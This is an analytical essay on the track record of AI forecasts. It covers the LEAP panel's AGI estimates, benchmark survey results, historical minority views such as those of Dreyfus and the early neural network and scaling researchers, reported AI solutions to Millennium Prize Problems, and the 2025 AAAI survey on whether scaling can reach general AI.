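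Early results like these exaggerate how often forecasters are too cautious. A record score can rise but not fall, so a forecast for December that is too low can be proven wrong in May, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Similarly, a prediction that AI won't do something in a given year can fail early but can't be confirmed until the year ends. For example, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of ten predictions, had by August already counted one as wrong, an 80% forecast that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old that year.

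### LEAP's forecasts of AGI

The spring 2026 survey also covered AGI, which LEAP defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A system that falls short in even one of these occupations doesn't qualify. Second, it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

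Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, but gave 2047 as the year.

The institute summarised the experts' result as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, which is easy to misread. The date applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. By the same arithmetic it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' even odds come in the late 2050s. (These figures are rough, since they multiply the medians of two separate answers.)

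Both groups had raised their forecasts of AI's impact since the previous summer. LEAP uses a ten-point scale of technological impact devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had been more sceptical, and their average rose almost twice as much. They now expect faster progress on METR's measure than the experts do, giving a 50% chance that AI will be able to do eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts give the same chance by 2030.

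### When the panel's later opinion settles the question

It may never be obvious that AGI has arrived, so LEAP uses the panel's later opinion to resolve the question. This makes the forecast possible to score, but it combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone who answers 80% may be nearly certain that AGI will arrive but less sure that the panel will recognise it. For forecasts that reach into the 2090s, few of today's panelists will still be able to vote.

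The pseudonymous blogger titotal found that this kind of question had caused a mistake in LEAP's first report. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described it as the chance that panelists would choose "rapid".

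These are three different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if progress is slower. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, her best estimate of the percentage who will choose "rapid" is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 = 35%. An answer of 23% would be her best estimate only if she gave rapid progress about a 5% chance.

Readers can't convert the answers back, because nobody knows which question the panelists thought they were answering. The full text ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. The LEAP team corrected the report but defended the format, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that this one question did not affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about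 AI progress in general. The proposed remedy was to ask panelists directly for their own probability and to add a separate question that can be scored.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, although Murphy and colleagues describe it as one in which AI stays close to its current level. A panelist who expected less progress than that had no suitable answer, and reading three ambitious scenarios may have raised everyone's expectations.

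### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thought a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months. The upper end of that range is three times as long as the leaders predicted, which is more than slightly too optimistic.

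Todd's forecasts also mostly underestimated progress. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was 23% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists', and Todd reports that AI reached 53% a year early. Todd's forecast of six hours on METR's measure by the end of 2026 seemed on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high.

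One participant selected the questions in this comparison when many of the outcomes were already known. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and the comparison supports that view. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, so by October only those that were too low could have been proven wrong. Company leaders also make most of their predictions in interviews and essays, often without probabilities, so their record isn't strictly comparable with the panel's.

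Optimists look worse in a different selection of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*. It includes the programmer Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to $100,000 that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, with AGI defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin does. HOC did not achieve this. The list marks the sceptic Gary Marcus as correct for predicting that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks that year. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which the company compares to a country of geniuses in a data center, is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged the forecast very unlikely to come true, but considered such systems more likely than not within ten years.

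*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, made a detailed and very aggressive forecast in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with the outcomes and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this to about 75% in a preliminary update. At those speeds, a change that the scenario fits into 12 months would take 16 to 18. The 65% figure came from averaging across categories, and averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75% even before the update.

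AI progressed faster overall in the scenario than in reality, but the largest AI company earned less. Todd notes that the scenario had it earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Small effects on the economy

Forecasters did better on GDP and jobs. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects by late 2026, and none had appeared by October. Some company leaders were further off here than the panel. According to Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2026 that the technological predictions had been roughly right but the social and economic ones quite wrong. The economist David Autor suggested that leaders may have noticed either that the labor market was changing more slowly than they expected or that it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy.

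In a survey of about 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026, 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts' median forecast for economic growth was only 2.5% a year, close to the historical trend, according to Swedroe in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

A forecaster can be right about the economy for the wrong reason. Someone who expected little economic change because they thought AI would improve slowly was wrong about AI, but would still score well on GDP. Forecasters who expected rapid improvement and slow adoption understood the situation better, but they would get the same score.

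Benchmarks may also overstate how much AI can do in ordinary work. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that test-makers favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, while real projects are messier. Internal OpenAI data showed that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. A forecaster who underestimated benchmark results may therefore have been about right, or even too high, on useful ability. However, the data come from a few companies and a few months, and Anthropic had not published comparable figures.

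### A survey that was close

One group of forecasters predicted most of the benchmark results nearly right. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict results for the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed the answers of 421 participants. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

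| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

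The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors offset each other in the combined figure. On SWE-Bench Verified, the group was somewhat too optimistic.

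Participants were also reasonably well calibrated about benchmarks. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but only 58% of the time for company revenue. Calibration may be worse for longer-term forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% confidence intervals for outcomes in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be correct, regardless of the outcome.

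Results outside the benchmarks were mixed. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. It gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

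The most important result for AGI is that participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, though they predicted faster progress on the benchmarks. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good).

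The survey group was about right on benchmarks, and its median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that this would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030. However, the same reasoning would support the later dates of people who forecast the benchmarks equally well. People who agree on next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades and whose disagreement with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is largely about whether benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards AGI.

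### Why so many forecasts were too low

Superforecasters learn to start from base rates, and in most subjects large changes are rare. This habit fits their XPT results well, since they did worse than the experts on AI and better on green technology. It doesn't fully explain them, because the domain experts' AI forecasts were also too low. Starting from a base rate can also make a forecast too high. Some participants in the AI Digest survey started from how quickly earlier benchmarks had reached their ceiling and overestimated the SWE-Bench Verified score, predicting nearly 90%.

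The evidence that people misjudged growth is stronger. XPT superforecasters expected spending on training AI systems to rise 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Over eight years, spending would roughly double at the superforecasters' rates and grow by a factor of 10 to 180 at Epoch AI's. The experts' range of 5.7% to 19.5% a year was not much closer to Epoch AI's.

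Todd describes a similar mistake with test scores, where people naturally expect steady gains even if the score is doubling. After a rise from 2% to 4%, doubling gives 8%, 16% and 32%, while steady gains give 6%, 8% and 10%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they can keep doubling only while they are low. Epoch AI also found that some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had not extended the existing trend at all and had relied on a feeling that the test was hard.

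Todd's other explanation is that AI progress sped up after 2024 and forecasters were slow to believe it. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one. This could explain many of LEAP's early misses, but Steinhardt's forecasters had already underestimated progress between 2021 and 2023, before the speed-up. *AI 2027* predicted further acceleration and overestimated progress on most measures.

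Some of the error came from out-of-date starting figures. The AI Digest survey gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' total annualised revenue, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI. The real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure explains roughly 40% of the miss, and the rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

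LEAP's forecasts of AI use at work had the same problem. The survey gave panelists an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024, but the economists who produced it later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%. Their forecasts were too low, but they had expected use to double, and it rose by only about 40% from the revised figure.

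## Minority views in AI that proved right or wrong

The minority of LEAP's experts who expected the fastest progress on FrontierMath were closer to the truth than the majority. People who defend unpopular views about AI like to cite bigger upsets from the field's history, in which a few dissenters saw what most experts missed. The dissenters in the best-known cases were right about something, though not always about what people now credit them with, and many other dissenters were just as confident but wrong.

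### Dreyfus against Simon and Minsky

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online collection, lists all three as failures. It also lists a 1970 forecast that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. *Life* magazine attributed the forecast to Minsky, who later said the magazine had misquoted him.

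Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 1965, and in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Dreyfus saw quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty in chess, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. He thought the difficulty arose in all four because programs of the time followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and he argued that people mostly don't think that way. A good chess player notices the few moves worth considering without examining the rest, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. Writing rules for this would require further rules about when each rule applies, and so on without end.

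He was right about the dates. No computer was close to the chess title in 1968, and no machine could do all human work in 1985. He was also largely right about symbolic methods. Decades of effort to write down common sense as rules and facts never produced a program that could hold an ordinary conversation. The systems that can do so now learned from examples.

But Dreyfus also made the broader claim that digital computers could not reach high levels of skill in areas such as chess and language, because such skill takes a human body, human needs and a life among other people. In chess, he pointed to how quickly the number of possibilities grows. With about 35 legal moves per position, looking ahead four moves by each side means examining 35⁸, or about 2 trillion, positions. The arithmetic is correct, but programmers found ways to skip most of the positions without changing the result, which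 in the best case leaves only about 3 million. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, won by the brute-force search that Dreyfus had thought hopeless, examining about 200 million positions a second. Language models later learned to translate and converse without bodies.

Dreyfus allowed that machines built more like brains might succeed. He and his brother Stuart wrote sympathetically about neural networks in 1988, but doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it shared much of the human way of life. Today's networks run on ordinary digital computers, so his general claim about digital computers failed, though his criticism of hand-written rules held up.

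Dreyfus may not have been in a minority on timing. Nobody surveyed AI researchers in the 1960s, and historians know the "majority view" mainly from a few famous people. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, almost all expected human-level machines to take at least 20 years. Ordinary researchers may have been closer to Dreyfus than to Simon.

An outsider could have discounted the optimists' dates at the time. In 1967, a year before the chess deadline, programs still played at amateur level. A committee advising the US government had reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. But an outsider could not have judged from this whether digital computers would ever succeed, because the failure of existing programs is weak evidence about future ones.

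### The neural network researchers

Neural networks consist of many simple units whose connections change strength as the network learns. In the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections have strict limits. Such a unit multiplies its inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights, adds a constant b and switches on if the total is above zero. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is 1. That requires:

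w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. So no choice of weights works, regardless of the amount of training data.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "both are 1", and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could compute more, but they suspected that studying such networks would lead nowhere, partly because nobody had a good way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a training method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Minsky and Papert's theorem was correct, but it was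 a mistake to extend it by intuition to networks with more layers.

Interest in neural networks rose in the late 1980s and fell again in the 1990s, because other methods worked as well or better on the small data sets of the time and were easier to analyze. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks. They argued that a network should learn which features of an image or sound matter, rather than rely on features designed by researchers, and that more data and faster computers would make this work.

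No one polled researchers in this period either. Much of the evidence that the majority was sceptical comes from the later recollections of the winners, who may exaggerate how alone they were. But some of it dates from before their success. Early in 2012, LeCun publicly complained that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a neural network paper that reported record accuracy.

Later that year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it for about a week on 1.2 million pictures, using two graphics cards made for computer games. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

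In 2000 an outsider had little reason to side with the minority, whose main argument was about computers and data that did not yet exist. By 2011 there was evidence that didn't depend on anyone's theory. Neural networks had reduced errors in speech recognition, and a Swiss team's network had recognized traffic signs more accurately than the average human volunteer. Someone who followed contest results rather than expert opinion could have noticed the change a year or so early.

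### The few who expected larger language models to keep improving

A similar disagreement began within the field soon after neural networks came to dominate it. Before 2020, a small group, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, expected language models to keep getting better as they grew. Many language specialists thought a system trained to predict the next word would learn surface patterns and then stop improving in the ways that mattered.

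This minority had measurements. Researchers at Baidu reported in 2017 that errors in several tasks fell smoothly as the amount of data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published a formula for language models. When data and training time are not the limit, the prediction error L depends on the number of adjustable connections N:

L(N) ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the error by 10^−0.076 = 0.84, a reduction of about 16%. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. Its error was close to the extrapolated trend, and it could do tasks such as translation and simple arithmetic when its instructions included a few examples.

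Expert opinion on scaling before 2020 is poorly documented. The best survey is from 2022, when Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 researchers in language technology whether scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed. The respondents had guessed that 47% would, so researchers' impressions of their colleagues' views were a poor guide to expert opinion on this question.

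By early 2020, anyone could have checked the modest claim, that larger models would predict text better, by reading a graph. The scaling formula did not show which abilities would come with a lower prediction error, or how useful they would be. People who expected GPT-3 to be impressive were extending a measured trend, but expecting AGI required a further assumption about what that trend would lead to. The success of the modest claim is some evidence for the larger claim that scaling would lead to AGI, since it removed one way scaling could have failed early.

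### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

In the 1958 paper with the chess forecast, Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. It took far longer, but AI still started solving famous problems decades earlier than most AI researchers expected.

According to Todd, researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Only one had been solved when the researchers answered.

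The same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Solving hard mathematical problems is one of those tasks, so it can't come 12 years later than all of them. The 2023 round had a smaller inconsistency, with 2047 for every task and about 2050 for unsolved mathematics, based on the 27 years that VentureBeat reported. AI Impacts gave different questions to different people and combined some of the answers differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reader with no mathematical training could have seen in early 2024 that at least one of the dates needed more thought.

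Other groups forecast slightly different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | AI can solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median of about 2054 | Happened about 28 years early |
| LEAP's experts | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps, by 2040 | 60% | Happened |
| Todd | AI solves such a problem by December 2027 | 7% | Happened |
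| Metaculus users | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 | Unclear |
| Eric Schmidt | World-class AI mathematicians within a year of June 2025 | "Likely" | Disputable |
| Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis | The same | "Pure fantasy" | Disputable |

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The outcome favors the first group over the second by at least 2.7 to 1, which is useful evidence about whose judgement to trust, but it comes from only one question. The panel's score also depends heavily on the deadline. A 60% forecast for 2040 has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but AIgazine, an AI news site, reports that the experts gave only 20% for 2030, which would score 0.64.

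On Metaculus (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. The group was tiny, but its median date was much earlier than the date from over a thousand AI researchers, even though its question set a stricter condition.

### What Schmidt predicted and what Marcus called fantasy

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on the technology podcast Moonshots (2025) that world-class AI mathematicians were "likely" to appear "in the next one year", and world-class AI programmers within one or two years. The interview was recorded on 5 June and released in mid-July. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress on unsolved problems, but Schmidt did not mention the Millennium Prize Problems in the forecast.

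Schmidt argued that mathematics and programming use much more limited languages than ordinary speech, and that a system can practise them without sensors or data from the outside world, so more electricity means more progress. He called the expectation that AI would soon take over most mathematical and programming tasks the "San Francisco consensus" because, in his experience, most people there held it, although it was a minority view among AI researchers.

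Days after the release, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the result "awfully impressive" but dismissed Schmidt's prediction as "pure fantasy". They argued that the skills an Olympiad tests are far from the most important ones in research. By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. The companies had also explained so little that outsiders could not tell whether their techniques would work on other problems.

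Many mathematicians had similar doubts. In June the president of the Clay Institute had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the prize problems. Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known answers and take an afternoon, an open problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career and remain unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected even the Olympiad result so soon.

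In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, within the year Schmidt gave. Two months later, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). That was a year and six weeks after the interview was recorded, and a year and a few days after its release. Whether these results made the systems "world-class mathematicians" depends on what the phrase means. Shortly before the first prize problem was solved, Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, judged AI far less capable than experienced academic mathematicians, despite stunning results at the level of PhD researchers.

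Schmidt was therefore roughly right, though possibly slightly early. Marcus and Davis were right that an Olympiad medal does not prove research ability. But they were badly wrong to treat the forecast as absurd, when they would have lost little by calling it unlikely.

### The Navier–Stokes result

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced the first AI solution of a Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of four official statements, A to D, settles the problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves C and D, which state that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

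A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. People chose the problem, set different groups to work on different statements and passed useful ideas between the groups. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce a version in Lean, in which a computer checks every step, so the mathematics is settled. The prize is still undecided. Todd noted in October that formal validation could take several years, probably because the Clay Institute requires publication and then a two-year wait. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

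There is a separate dispute over who deserves credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI says it began working on the problem after hearing rumors of their research and saw none of it, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. The dispute doesn't affect LEAP's question, which counts substantial help from AI, but it could decide Metaculus's question, which requires AI to work independently.

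The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, so the event in LEAP's forecast has now happened twice. AI Impacts had published its survey, which gave a date of 2054, in the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof.

A careful outsider in July 2025 could have concluded that 2054 was much too late. The best FrontierMath score had risen more than tenfold with a single announcement, the Olympiad result had surprised specialists, and Schmidt's point about practising without outside data was easy to follow. But a high probability for 2026 would have been difficult to justify. Even Todd gave only 7% for a date more than a year later, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

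### Bold forecasts that failed

Schmidt's other predictions make his record less impressive. In April 2025 he said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, according to the transcript *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*. That did not happen. By June he was telling Moonshots that programmers would not disappear "at the moment", though junior ones would. He had also erred in the opposite direction, saying in 2017 that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI after years of scepticism (Hackett 2017, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*).

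Hinton's record is mixed as well. In 2016, four years after his ImageNet success, he advised people to stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists this as a failed prediction because the number of practising radiologists in the US has grown. Employment is an imperfect test of whether software reads scans better, since radiologists also advise doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for decisions. But his advice to stop training people was about employment, and following it would have worsened the shortage of radiologists. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

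Elon Musk told *The New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Five years later, in July 2025, 26 secondary-school students scored higher than the best AI systems at the Mathematical Olympiad. Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, and that forecast is still open. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025, which has also passed.

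A minority forecast that misses its date can still be closer than the majority's. Musk forecast AGI for 2025, and AI Impacts' respondents forecast it for 2042. Setting aside differences in definition, Musk's forecast will be closer if AGI arrives before mid-2033, and otherwise theirs will be. So far only Musk's has visibly failed, but this is only because his date came first.

Some earlier failures look much like the successes. In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec was confident that growing computing power would produce humanlike machines by around 2010. The Archive notes that the hardware forecast was right but humanlike ability did not result. Like the people who later predicted GPT-3's performance, Moravec extrapolated from a real trend, but he extrapolated much further. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, took inspiration from the brain, as neural network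 researchers did. In 2005 he said he would be surprised if genuinely intelligent machines took more than 15 years, but his approach has not produced them.

### Why such stories can't show how often minorities are right

People remember Hinton's persistence with neural networks because it succeeded. Researchers who spent the same decades on ideas that failed rarely appear in histories of AI. A list of famous dissenters therefore overrepresents those who were right.

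Suppose a fraction b of all minority views are right, and that people remember a fraction r of the right ones and f of the wrong ones. Then:

share of remembered views that were right = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

If 10% of minority views are right, and people remember 90% of those but only 5% of the wrong ones, then 67% of the remembered views are right (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)). Someone who knows only the remembered cases would think that dissenters are usually right, when nine out of ten are wrong. If just 1% of minority views are right, and people remember them at the same rates, 15% of the remembered ones are right. Nobody knows the actual rates at which people remember right and wrong views, so nobody can use the remembered cases to work out how often minority views are right.

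The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has the opposite selection bias. It accepts only failed and open forecasts, so it can't show whether bold predictions fail 50% or 99% of the time. Its standards are also uneven. It includes the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 judgement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before 2000. If Good meant 51%, his Brier score would be 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The archive also includes goals, such as Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 aim of beating human performance at the main senses within five to ten years.

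Dissenters who proved right about the ImageNet contest, GPT-3 and the prize problems could point beforehand to good results on smaller or easier tasks, but so could some who proved wrong. Hinton had good results on images when he made his mistaken 2016 forecast about radiology, and the AI programs of the 1950s and 1960s had proved simple theorems and played passable draughts. To learn how much weight such early results deserve, someone would have to count how often they led nowhere.

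### The record that would be needed

A fair count of how often minority views prove right has to begin before the outcomes are known. Researchers would need to survey experts on many technical questions, record the probability each expert gives to a precisely defined event happening by a fixed date, and keep every minority answer, including those that attracted no interest. They could later score the majority and the minority on the same events. Recording probabilities matters because a minority can be useful without usually being right. If a minority gives a 20% chance to events that others dismiss, and a fifth of those events happen, its forecasts are well calibrated.

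There are also too few cases to estimate precisely how often minority views prove right. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error of an estimate from n independent cases is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n). With 16 cases that is 10 percentage points, so a rough 95% range would run from almost zero to 40%. Narrowing the range to between 10% and 30% takes 64 cases. The history of AI doesn't contain 64 well-documented, independent disputes between a majority and a minority of experts, and in the most famous ones nobody polled experts to find out what the majority thought.

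Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that too few AGI forecasts have resolved to check calibration. LEAP comes closest to the right design because it records many experts' answers to the same questions in advance. So far its optimistic minority has done well on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems, but both results depended on how quickly AI improved at mathematics, so they count as little more than one case.

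## The 2025 AAAI survey: will scaling current methods reach general AI?

The AAAI survey is the usual evidence that most AI researchers doubt that scaling current methods will reach general AI, but it lacks the probabilities, deadlines and precise definitions needed for a fair comparison. The weight its 76% figure deserves depends on who answered and how they understood the question.

### Who answered, and when

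The survey supplemented a report on 17 topics, from reasoning to geopolitics, that a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Francesca Rossi, then the president of AAAI, led the panel and also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so the association's staff sent out a questionnaire on the same topics. The 475 people who responded were not a random sample, and the report's description of the survey gives no response rate. Most respondents worked mainly in academia, and 19% worked mainly in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students.

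Rossi announced the finished report at AAAI's annual conference, as AIhub (2025) noted, and the AAAI programme lists the panel's session for 1 March. The answers therefore date from before March 2025. OpenAI had released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, only in September 2024. (A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.)

Participants chose their topics, so the 76% is probably a share of only those who answered the questions on AGI. About 55% of participants answered the questions on reasoning. If the same share answered those on AGI, about 260 people rated the prospects of scaling, and about 200 of them, or 42% of all participants, were doubtful. Participants who skipped the AGI questions may well have agreed, but they gave no opinion.

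Respondents also tended to choose topics they work on. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. They probably know more about it than other researchers, and they are also more likely to favor a particular approach.

### What the answer leaves open

According to the report's chapter on AGI, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The panel took this as doubt that current machine learning is sufficient for general intelligence.

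The result has no date, so even someone who expected scaling to take until 2100 could have answered "likely". It also uses words instead of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as a chance of at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Suppose the 76% who doubted scaling meant a 25% chance on average and everyone else meant 70%. The average probability that scaling would work is then 36%. If the doubters meant 5%, the average is 21%. A government might reasonably plan for AGI in both cases, but an average of 36% would hardly mean that the respondents as a group had rejected scaling.

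Respondents also had no common definition of AGI to work with. The Decoder notes that the field lacks formal definitions and agreed tests.

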